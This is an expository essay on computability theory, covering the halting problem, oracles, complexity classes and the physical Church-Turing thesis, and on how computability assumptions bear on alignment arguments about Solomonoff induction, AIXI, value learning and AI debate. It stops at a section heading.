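# Computability assumptions in arguments about specifying and overseeing AI

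## What does it mean for something to be computable?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer. It grew out of work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the mid-1930s. Its central result is that some precisely stated questions have correct answers that no program can reliably deliver. The theory bears on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, because many alignment arguments treat the physical world, a person's values, or a human supervisor's judgement as the output of a program. Authors often leave this assumption unstated. How much it matters depends on what "computable" means, and the word has several exact meanings that people easily confuse.

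### Programs and the halting problem

Turing began by considering a person working with pencil and paper. Logicians call a method *effective* if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Long multiplication is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) credits Turing with proposing a formal replacement for this informal idea in 1936.

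That replacement is the Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the scanner, a finite table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A Turing machine can do whatever a program in any modern programming language can do, if speed doesn't matter. One such machine, the universal machine, takes a description of any other machine as its input and reproduces that machine's behaviour. Ordinary computers run software in the same way, so computer scientists use "Turing machine" and "program" interchangeably.

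A function is *computable* if some program returns the right output for every input. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if a single program always stops with the correct answer, whatever the input. "Question" here means a family of cases, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of every whole number.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is the standard example of an undecidable problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose some program H always answers correctly. We can then use H to build another program, Q, which takes the text of a program p as input and works as follows.

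1. Q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "yes", Q goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", Q stops at once.

When Q runs on its own text, it halts, by construction, exactly if H's answer is that it does not halt. So H is wrong about this case, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, and therefore no such H exists.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving the halting problem undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, find neither the problem nor the self-referential argument in his 1936 paper, where the machines run forever by design. Turing proved that closely related questions are undecidable, such as whether a program ever prints a given symbol. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis put the phrase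 "halting problem" into print in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the symbol-printing question translates easily into the halting problem.

The halting theorem rules out a single method that determines, for every program, whether it halts. People and programs can still determine this for many particular programs, and they do so every day. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends the result from halting to every non-trivial question about what function a program computes.

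### Answers that come without a signal

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. We can see how by starting with a single universal program, U, whose input x can contain any other program along with that program's data. Davis originally posed the halting problem this way, for one fixed machine at a time. Hamkins and Nenu point out that when the machine is universal, its halting problem is as hard as the general one.

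"Does U halt on x within a million steps?" is decidable. Run U for a million steps and look.

"Does U halt on x?" is only *semi-decidable*. One can run U on x and report "yes" if it stops. This procedure eventually confirms every yes, but when the answer is no it runs forever, and an observer who has waited a year cannot tell whether U will never stop or just needs more time. Many mathematical questions are like this. For example, one can look for an integer solution to a polynomial equation with integer coefficients by trying all the integers in turn, which will find a solution if one exists. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that the question of whether such a solution exists is complete for the semi-decidable questions, a result that *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives for equations of degree four. A program that decided this question could therefore be used to decide halting.

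The same halting question is also *limit-computable*. Suppose you write "no" on a sheet of paper, start running U on x, and replace "no" with "yes" if U ever stops. The answer on the paper changes at most once, and it is eventually right and stays right. But while the paper says "no", nothing marks that answer as final. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, arrived at the idea by asking what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) places the passage from the computable to the non-computable in not knowing at any finite time whether another revision will come.

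Limit-computability covers more questions than semi-decidability. One example is "Does U run forever on x?" A program can answer this in the limit by writing "yes" and changing it to "no" if U halts. But no program confirms every yes. If one did, it could run alongside U on x, one of the two would always produce a result, and halting would be decidable. Emil Post proved in 1944 that a question is decidable exactly when its yes cases and its no cases are both semi-decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the argument.

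### Why every finite function is computable

Every function with only finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can store the full table of inputs and outputs and look up the answer. The definition requires only that such a program exist, so a function can be computable even if nobody knows which program computes it.

The function that maps each of the first thousand programs in some numbered list to whether it halts is computable, because a correct table of its thousand answers exists. Someone who knew only how many of the programs halt, say 612, could run all thousand together, wait until 612 had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. The count is between 0 and 1,000, so one of 1,001 short programs, each with a different count built in, gives the right answer in every case, though this reasoning doesn't show which one. The halting theorem applies only because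 the full list of programs is infinite.

The same observation makes some claims about human judgement trivially true. If a person would answer yes or no to any question of up to 1,000 characters, and each answer depends only on the wording, then a table could hold all the answers, so the person's judgement is computable. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, the table would need more than 10^1477 rows, and someone would have to fill in the answers. An argument that requires a program people can find, or one of manageable size, therefore needs much more than computability.

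### Real numbers and infinite inputs

Quantities in physics and in decision theory are usually real numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits. No program finishes printing such a number, so the definition has to ask for something less. The obvious choice, and Turing's first one, was a program that prints the digits one after another. Hamkins and Nenu explain why that fails. Consider the sum

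0.2222… + 0.7777…

If each pair of digits keeps adding up to nine, the result is 0.9999…. If a later pair adds up to ten or more, the carry passes back through every earlier digit and the sum begins with 1. If a later pair adds up to less than nine, the sum is below 1. So a program that adds two numbers digit by digit cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum.

No cleverer program gets round this. Suppose an adding program existed. Let the first number be 0.2222… forever. Let a second program print 7s while it runs the adding program on the pair and watches for the first digits of the sum. If the sum starts 0.9, the second program switches to 8s, which forces a carry. If the sum starts 1.0, it switches to 0s, which keeps the total below 1. The adding program is wrong either way. (A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own output in this manner.)

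The modern definition uses approximations instead of digits. A real number is computable if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 1/2^n of it. Addition then causes no difficulty, because the sum of two close approximations is close to the true sum. The same numbers are computable under both definitions, which differ only in how programs represent them.

Functions of real numbers follow the same pattern. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (Szudzik, 2012) uses a version due to Lacombe, which represents each real number by a sequence of shrinking intervals. A function is computable if a program can turn any sequence of intervals that closes in on the input into one that closes in on the output. Szudzik's example is a particle moving at 3 metres per second from a starting point x₀, so that its position at time t is x₀ + 3t. If the starting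 point lies between a and b, and the time between c and d, then the position lies between a + 3c and b + 3d. With a starting point between 1.0 and 1.1 metres and a time between 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, the position is between 7.0 and 7.4 metres. Input intervals 0.0025 metres and 0.0025 seconds wide are enough to give an interval for the position that is one centimetre wide.

A program that computes a function of an infinite input must produce the output, to within any requested error, after reading only a finite part of the input. This applies to infinite sequences as well as real numbers. For example, suppose a function takes an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and returns half the first term, plus a quarter of the second, plus an eighth of the third, and so on. After n terms, the unread terms can add at most 1/2^n, so the function is computable. Now suppose a function returns 1 if a 1 occurs anywhere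 in the sequence and 0 if none does. After a program has read a million 0s, a 1 may or may not appear later, so either answer could be wrong and the function is not computable, even though its definition is shorter.

A function on the real numbers is also uncomputable if its value jumps suddenly. No program can tell in general whether a number is exactly zero or just very close to it, so no program can compute a function whose value jumps at zero. Computable functions on the real numbers are therefore always continuous.

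### Oracles

In 1939, Turing introduced another device, the *oracle*, to compare undecidable problems with one another. An oracle is a black box that answers any question of some fixed kind in a single step. A program with an oracle is an ordinary program that can also submit questions to the box and use the answers. Proofs about such programs rely only on each question having a fixed answer, so the box can represent a solution to the halting problem or, in some work on AI oversight, a human being.

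A function is computable *relative to* an oracle if some program with access to that oracle computes it. The halting problem is trivially decidable relative to a halting oracle, but the halting problem for programs that use that oracle is not. The earlier proof still applies, since the same contradiction follows when H and Q both have access to the oracle. Logicians say that a theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party is given the same oracle, and the undecidability of halting relativises. An oracle for this second halting problem leads to a third, harder one, and so on without end.

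On this ladder, the limit-computable questions are exactly the ones that a program with a halting oracle can decide. This equivalence is Shoenfield's limit lemma, which *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (2015) uses and proves.

If a program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually settles, we can use a halting oracle to find the final answer. At each stage, the oracle determines whether a search for a later guess that differs from the current one would ever halt. The first guess for which the search would never halt is the final answer.

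For the other direction, we start with a program that uses a halting oracle. At stage s, we run it for s steps without the oracle and answer each of its queries provisionally: "yes" if the program being queried has halted within s steps, and "no" otherwise. The full computation makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage on, all the provisional answers are right and the output stops changing.

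The question of whether a given program halts on every possible input is one level higher in the hierarchy, so no procedure that revises its guesses is sure to settle on the right answer for every program.

### Time and memory

Computability sets no limit on time or memory, so a function is computable even if the program for it needs longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theory takes these limits into account by measuring how many steps or how much memory a program uses relative to the length n of its input. A program runs in *polynomial* time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In *exponential* time, the length of the input appears in the exponent, as in 2^n. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

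A complexity class collects the problems that are solvable within a stated limit. Seven classes come up repeatedly in the theory of AI oversight.

| Class | Which yes-or-no questions belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program answers in polynomial time | Does this road network connect these two towns? |
| NP | A program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Can three colours cover the nodes of this network so that no two linked nodes match? |
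| PSPACE | A program answers with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size? |
| EXP | A program answers in exponential time | Does this program halt within N steps, where the input gives N in decimal digits? |
| NEXP | A program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time | The three-colour question, for a network so large that only a short program describes its links |
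| R | A program answers, with no limit on time or memory (the decidable questions) | Is this statement about whole numbers true, if it uses addition but no multiplication? |
| RE | A program confirms every "yes" (the semi-decidable questions) | Does this program halt on this input? |

Each class contains the ones above it. A program with polynomial memory can try every possible proof for an NP question, reusing the same space for each, so NP lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXP because polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so a program that runs for more steps than that has repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

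Mathematicians have proved that some of these classes differ. P is strictly smaller than EXP, NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, and R is strictly smaller than RE because the halting problem is in RE but not in R. No one has proved whether P differs from NP or from PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that P and NP differ as "a standard but unproved assumption", and much reasoning about what a limited judge can check rests on similar assumptions. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found in 1975 that P equals NP relative to some oracles and differs from it relative to others, so no proof that relativises can settle whether P equals NP.

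### Three claims under one name

The original Church–Turing thesis, from 1936, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following an effective method. It does not imply that a brain or the universe must be computable, though people often cite "the Church–Turing thesis" as a reason to think so. The main evidence for the thesis is that very different attempts to define effective calculation, by Turing, Church and others, all picked out the same functions. Most logicians regard it as secure, although it links an informal idea to a formal one and Turing did not think it could be proved.

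The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process computes a function that a Turing machine cannot. The agreement among definitions of calculation is no evidence for this, because those definitions all concern what a person can do by rote. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, made this mistake in 1980 when he took the agreement to show something about every possible mechanism. An imaginary machine could perform its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. It could write "0" on a square, simulate some program, and change the "0" to "1" if the program halts. The "0" is a revisable guess, as before, but no revision can come after two moments, so the square then holds the correct answer to whether the program halts. The machine involves no logical contradiction,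 so only physics could rule it out.

The thesis also depends heavily on what "computes" means. Szudzik describes a detector that reads 0 or 1 at random at each moment. Any infinite sequence of readings is possible, including sequences that no program could produce. Yet nobody could use the detector to calculate a chosen function, because a second run may give different readings. Such randomness is consistent with the thesis as worded above, but it would refute the stronger claim that a program can predict everything that happens. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes the question of whether the physical thesis is true from the question of whether existing methods can simulate known physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the truth of the physical claim is an open question.

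The efficiency version is usually called the extended Church–Turing thesis. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's formulation, if any hardware computes a function in time T(n), a Turing machine can do so in time T(n)^k for some fixed k. Quantum computers are the main challenge to it, because they can in principle factor large numbers in polynomial time, and no one knows how to do that on an ordinary machine. If they succeed, they would refute the efficiency version but not the physical thesis, since an ordinary machine can simulate a quantum computer given exponentially more time.

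### Where alignment arguments rely on computability

Assumptions of this kind enter alignment arguments through physics, through values and through oversight.

For physics, the standard model of an ideal learner predicts its observations by weighing every program that could have produced them. The usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate assumes that some program describes the world. For values, a plan to have an AI infer a person's utility function from their choices and then act on it usually assumes that a program can compute the function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how good it is for that person. For oversight, AI debate has two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. The best-known theorem about debate models the judge as a polynomial-time program and shows that debate under optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE.

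## Is the physical world computable, and which alignment arguments need it to be?

People who discuss the physical Church–Turing thesis often have different claims in mind. The weakest version covers only computing systems, and holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that such a system computes. A stronger version holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. The strongest holds that a Turing machine can calculate every physical fact about every system. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), it is not known whether any of the three is correct. Several famous supposed exceptions count against only the strongest version, which hardly any alignment argument uses.

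### The case for the thesis

The logician Robin Gandy gave the best-known argument in 1980. He wanted to extend Turing's analysis of a person with pencil and paper, who changes one symbol at a time, to machines whose parts all change at once. He assumed that there are limits to how small a machine's parts can be and how fast signals can travel, and he turned these assumptions into four mathematical principles. One limits the number of types of basic part. Another, "local causation", requires each change to depend only on the immediate surroundings of the parts that change.

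These principles make a machine easy to simulate. Because the machine has finitely many types of part and each neighbourhood is limited in size, a finite table can list what every possible neighbourhood turns into. A program can look up the neighbourhoods one at a time, finishing them all before it starts the next step. Gandy proved that any device satisfying his principles computes only computable functions.

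Gandy also claimed that every discrete, deterministic mechanical device satisfies his principles, but this claim is not a theorem. *Practical intractability* (2012) defends the principles as reasonable because they respect relativity and quantum mechanics. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists devices that fall outside them, including analogue machines and some machines whose parts do not share a clock. Gandy noted that the thesis fails in a Newtonian world with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed.

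Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem. They too had to assume limits on the speed and density of information, and they warn that quantum theory as it stands could violate the thesis. The speed limit is standard physics, but the density limit is less settled, as *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out.

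In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for classical physics, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and the machine's states are discrete. Deutsch therefore used a universal quantum computer instead, but he did not prove that it satisfies the principle. Later authors require only simulation to any requested accuracy, and it is an open question whether a Turing machine can always achieve that. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, rejects Deutsch's view that this principle underlies the original Church–Turing thesis.

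Another argument that the physical world is computable starts from measurement. A reading from a metre stick is a whole number of its smallest divisions, so on this view measured quantities are really whole numbers. Szudzik traces this idea to the biologist Robert Rosen, who added that a program computes how the whole numbers change over time. The argument depends mostly on that addition. Without it, a device that accepts a whole number n could display 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each reading would be computable on its own because it has finite precision, but no single program could predict them all.

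*Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) deals with this gap by assuming only that the reported results of laboratory protocols are computable. This is safer than assuming that the whole universe is computable, but it is still an assumption.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one.

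Suppose a wave starts at rest, with the same height f(r) at every point a distance r from some centre, and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. At time t, its height at the centre is

f(t) + t·f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. So at time 1 the height is f(1) + f′(1).

Suppose f is the sum of infinitely many ripples near distance 1. A program generates them by running all the programs in a numbered list side by side and adding a ripple each time one halts. If the nth program to halt is program number k, the nth ripple is at most 1/2^n high, with a slope of 1/2^k at distance 1 and no steeper slope anywhere. A program can compute f, because all the ripples after the nth add at most 1/2^n to its height in total. But f′(1) is the sum of 1/2^k over every program k that halts. Its kth binary digit is 1 exactly when program k halts, so no program can compute f′(1) or the height at the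 centre.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is an open question whether the starting conditions for such a wave are physically possible. In water or air, the ripples would soon have to be smaller than a molecule, and the wave equation does not describe matter at that scale. The result would also be hard to check. A program near the top of the list may take a very long time to halt, and its ripple is then far too low to measure but still changes the central height noticeably. An experimenter who knew the starting heights only to within some fixed error could not predict the central height.

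### Computers that run forever

General relativity allows two travellers to part and meet again after different amounts of time have passed for each. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the difference can be infinite, with one traveller's endless journey lying entirely in the past of a single moment in the other's life. A computer making the endless journey could simulate a program and send a signal if the program halts. If the other traveller has received no signal by that moment, they know that the program never halts.

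This would refute even the most modest version of the thesis. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi describe a setup in which the observer falls into a rotating black hole and the computer stays outside. They conclude that some forms of the thesis fail if classical general relativity is the background theory. They set aside the question of what is computable in our actual universe, given everything known about it.

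Quantum effects appear to spoil the scheme. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, first consider anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime. The travelling computer is exposed to a constant temperature there. Over a limited period it is very unlikely to be hit by a particle energetic enough to destroy it, but over an infinite period it almost certainly will be.

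The black-hole version has the same problem and another one. Black holes evaporate, so someone would have to sustain this one by feeding it radiation, which would eventually destroy the computer. The observer also has to reach an inner horizon, and Borsten and Kim argue from a proposed principle of quantum gravity that anyone who tries to cross it burns up.

They also derive a general limit for flat spacetime. If an observer can survive temperatures up to T, the speed-up over an observer's time τ is at most e^(πTτ), in units where the physical constants equal 1. In ordinary units, an observer who can survive room temperature could gain a factor of roughly e^(10^14) in one second by accelerating at about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared. This limit is too high to matter in engineering, but it is finite, and no finite speed-up decides the halting problem. The black-hole part of the argument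 rests on unproved conjectures, so it is strong evidence but not a proof. On the other side, there is no working device, and according to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), nobody has shown that any proposed machine of this kind is physically realisable.

### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) studied materials whose particles sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. They call a material "gapped" if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap stays above some fixed amount as the grid grows. It is "gapless" if, in the limit of an infinite grid, the possible energies form a continuum starting at the lowest. They constructed a numbered family of materials in which material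 n is gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it does not. So no program can tell gapped from gapless for every material.

The construction hides a computer in the material's lowest-energy state, as follows.

1. That state contains the entire history of a computation, with all its steps superposed.
2. One number in the interaction rule has the digits of n in its binary expansion, and a quantum routine copies them onto the machine's tape.
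3. The halting state costs a little extra energy.
4. A single copy of the computation would make no difference on a large grid, so a tiling pattern that never repeats marks out squares of ever larger sizes, and a copy runs along an edge of each. If the machine halts, the number of copies that pay the penalty grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total energy.
5. A further layer of interactions converts this difference in energy into a difference in the gap.

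Any real sample is finite, and a program can calculate the gap of a finite grid. Only the question about the infinite limit is undecidable. Aaronson titled a blog post on this point *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer*. Finite samples can still mislead, since the gap may appear or vanish abruptly at some larger size, as Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable* (2015) explains. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that, for the infinite system, guaranteed upper limits on the gap within its interior can be found, but the gap cannot be computed from below.

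An impurity may destroy the effect. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) examines a later version of the construction, for chains of particles, and adds a term that acts on each particle separately and can be arbitrarily weak. For any given strength of this term, checking all chains up to a certain length, the same for every n, settles whether the material is gapped. The theorem covers one construction, and someone may find another that remains undecidable when such a term is added. Even then, only the strongest version of the thesis would fail. A program could still simulate any finite piece of the material for any finite time, just as it can simulate each step of a Turing machine without being able to tell whether the machine will ever stop.

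### Penrose on the brain

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human mathematical understanding is uncomputable. His argument resembles the proof of the halting theorem. Suppose a program A checks whether other programs run forever, and stops only when it has correctly established that one does. We can write a program C that runs A on C itself. If A stopped, C would stop too, and A's result would be wrong. So C runs forever, and A never establishes this. But we just have, so we seem to know something that A cannot establish.

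Penrose concluded that no program that we could know to be reliable can capture what mathematicians do. He proposed that the brain uses an undiscovered, uncomputable process connected with the collapse of quantum states.

The weak point is the assumption that we know A never makes a mistake. If A were an enormous program describing a mathematician's own reasoning, the mathematician might not recognise it and could not be sure it was reliable. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Without knowing that A is reliable, they cannot conclude that C runs forever, and they are in no better position than A. On the physics, Szudzik noted in 2012 that efforts to find experimental evidence for Penrose's view had not succeeded. It is hard to see what evidence would suffice, since a program could also have produced any finite list of correct answers.

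### An October 2026 argument against machine intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny that physics supports Deutsch's principle. They call it a conjecture and argue that modern physics offers only incomplete models that mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. The principle is unproven, but incomplete models are not evidence that nature is uncomputable, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that they are. They object that nobody can know a complex system's dynamics, which they do not regard as uncomputable "once known". An exact quantum simulation of a brain would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Their objection concerns which programs people can find, so it could hold in a fully computable universe.

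Landgrebe and Smith argue separately that artificial general intelligence is impossible because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture. They attribute much of AI's apparent progress to faulty tests. Some of their evidence is good. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material.

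Some of the evidence that Landgrebe and Smith cite counts against that prediction. They report that leading models scored roughly 23% on a later programming benchmark when it came out, even though it uses code that was not publicly available. Comparable models had scored above 70% on the earlier benchmark, but part of the drop reflects longer and harder tasks. Even so, a machine that could not cope with unfamiliar material at all would have scored close to zero. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models still show measurable, though lower, performance on tests built to keep the answers out of the training data.

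Landgrebe and Smith could reply that code is a tidy domain, unlike a conversation or a workplace. But their general argument doesn't show why a machine would need a complete mathematical model of itself or of the world even in those settings. They accept that human brains respond well to new situations, and brains do so without such a model.

### A table for a human life

Whatever physics turns out to be like, there is a simple reason to think that a person's behaviour is computable. A human life is finite, and a person can tell only finitely many inputs apart. Suppose, very generously, that the senses deliver ten billion bits per second for 100 years, which is about 3.2 billion seconds. A lifetime of experience then comes to 3.2 × 10^19 bits, and the number of possible lifetimes of experience is at most

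2^(3.2 × 10^19), or about 10^(9.5 × 10^18).

A table could list what the person would do at each moment in each of these. If chance plays a part, the table could list the probability of each action, rounded to one part in a trillion. The table is finite, so there is a program that looks up the answers. Even if the brain contained a halting oracle, the table would include the oracle's answers to every question the person had time to hear.

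The argument does depend on the number of inputs being finite. The Bekenstein bound gives some support for this, because it limits how many different states a system of a given size and energy can have. The form Borsten and Kim use gives a limit of about 2 × 10^45 bits for a sphere two metres across containing 80 kilograms of person and air. This limit is finite, though far more than anyone's senses could deliver.

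The table would be useless in practice. At ten bits per second, one minute of experience has 2^600 possibilities, or about 4 × 10^180, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Nobody could learn the table by watching the person, either. A century contains about 53 million minutes, so a complete recording of someone's life would fill in fewer than 10^8 rows. To predict the rest, an observer has to find regularities that carry over from one situation to another. The table's existence doesn't guarantee that such regularities exist or that anyone can find them.

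The table also covers only the life that a person could live. If an argument depends on what someone would conclude after thinking for an unlimited time, the inputs and memory are no longer bounded, so the table no longer applies.

### What the alignment arguments need

Some plans for safe AI involve running a copy of a human brain on a computer, in the hope that the copy will keep human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher John Searle, who in 1992 took the Church–Turing thesis to guarantee that a computer can simulate a brain. But the original thesis is about calculation by rote, so it doesn't guarantee this.

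An emulation only has to do what the original brain might well have done, because a living brain is noisy and would not behave identically if it could live the same day twice. The plan does need a program that someone can find, and the usual proposal is to scan the brain's parts, simulate each one and let the behaviour follow. The physical thesis matters here because it supports this method. If Penrose were right, a part-by-part simulation might go wrong however detailed the scan. A lookup table of the brain's behaviour would still exist, but that would be little help in finding a program that works.

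**Models of people.** An AI that serves people needs a model of how they will react to what it does, but the model only has to predict well. Like a weather forecast, it can give probabilities and leave out most of the detail. An uncomputable process in the brain would not matter if it rarely affected what people do, or if its effects looked like noise. Landgrebe and Smith's worry about changing conditions is more serious for this argument than anything about black holes or spectral gaps, because a model that fits past behaviour may fail once the AI has changed people's circumstances. Whether a learner that considers only computable worlds can cope with an uncomputable one is a separate question.

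Some proposals define an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would decide after long reflection. Predictions that are usually right may not be enough for this, because the program's output defines the goal and no later observation corrects it. Someone must be able to specify the program, even if nobody ever runs it to the end. Whether the simulation must also be exact depends on whose decision counts. If any reasonable continuation of the person will do, an approximate simulation may be acceptable. If the goal is the decision this particular person would have reached, small errors matter, because two simulations that differ slightly at the start could reach different answers after years of reflection.

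## What happens to a learner that considers only computable worlds?

The ideal learner that weighs every program as an explanation of what it observes considers only computable worlds. If physics or people turned out to be uncomputable, such a learner would start out certain of something false. How much that matters depends on whether the learner only has to predict or also has to act.

### A mixture of every program

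Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal predictor in 1964. Suppose that observations arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, and take a universal Turing machine U that can add to its output but never erase it. Feed U coin flips as its program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output starts with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that make U print a string starting with x.

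Each program ends at the last bit that U has to read. A given program of length L has probability 1/2^L, so short programs contribute most. To predict the bit that follows x, the learner compares M(x0) with M(x1).

M is also a weighted average of predictors, one for each way that a program can assign probabilities. If a predictor ν has weight w, then M(x) is at least w·ν(x), because the other terms in the average are never negative. This has a useful consequence if we measure surprise in bits, so that an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p). A coin flip costs one bit, and an event with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Taking logarithms gives

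total surprise of M ≤ total surprise of ν + log₂(1/w).

If a 100-bit program generates the data exactly, the mixture's total surprise never exceeds 100 bits, however long the data. It therefore gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less no more than 100 times. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar bound for data from a computable random process. If a predictor that already knew the process would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a fixed multiple of √E.

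### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If it plans up to step m, it picks the action aₜ that maximises

Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Each Σ runs over the possible next percepts, and each max runs over the agent's possible actions. The last factor, ξ, is Solomonoff's prior adapted to worlds that react to the agent. It sums 2^(−length of q) over every program q that responds to the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ.

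*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as optimal in an "arbitrary computable but unknown environment", and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound on intelligence. AIXI is the upper bound by definition, because intelligence here is measured as average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

The usual guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called *realizability*. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes that the environment is computable. Leike and Hutter call the realizability condition rather weak because the class of hypotheses is so large.

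A learner that considers far fewer worlds shows what can go wrong when the true one is not among them. Suppose it assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and estimates the chance of heads from past flips. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers a coin that gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first seven flips, the learner puts the chance of heads at 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. Its estimate never stops swinging.

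Even in a computable world, AIXI learns only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices of U make the prior "dogmatic", with a very high initial weight on one environment. If that environment punishes all exploration, AIXI may never explore and so never find out that the punishment isn't real.

Value learning also requires the environment to be computable, and that environment includes the people whose values the AI is trying to learn. One person's finite life is always computable, because a program can print a stored record of it. But that program is as long as the record, so the bound permits as much surprise as guessing every bit by coin flip. The guarantee is useful only if a much shorter program describes how the person behaves.

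Even good predictions would not be enough, because AIXI's models are arbitrary programs and, as *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) points out, it is hard to connect human values to anything inside them.

### The aliens' black box

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the restriction to computable worlds in a mailing-list post, *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005). Dai imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and says that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens claim to make black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. They provide one free sample and offer to sell more boxes at a reasonable price, but nobody may look inside them.

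Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy boxes for their families. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its programmers gave it Solomonoff's prior, so it announces that halting oracles have zero probability and that the sample must have been right so far by pure chance.

Dai concludes that the prior doesn't fully capture what people mean by learning from experience, since people would be open to evidence of uncomputable phenomena. A prior over programs that have a halting oracle would allow for these boxes, but it would give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those programs.

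Dai had earlier suggested weighting each object by the length of its shortest description in set theory. This fails for a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement, because set theory cannot define its own truth. Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds an argument that applies to any prior P. "The first object to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number" is itself a short description of that object, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should have given it a higher probability.

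Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, raised the problem again, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior only has to do as well as any computable predictor and need not assume a computable universe. As far as anyone knows, people who reason about uncomputable physics do so by a computable process, so the mixture already includes their way of predicting. By the inequality above, it can do worse than they do by at most a fixed number of bits.

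### How surprising the box would be

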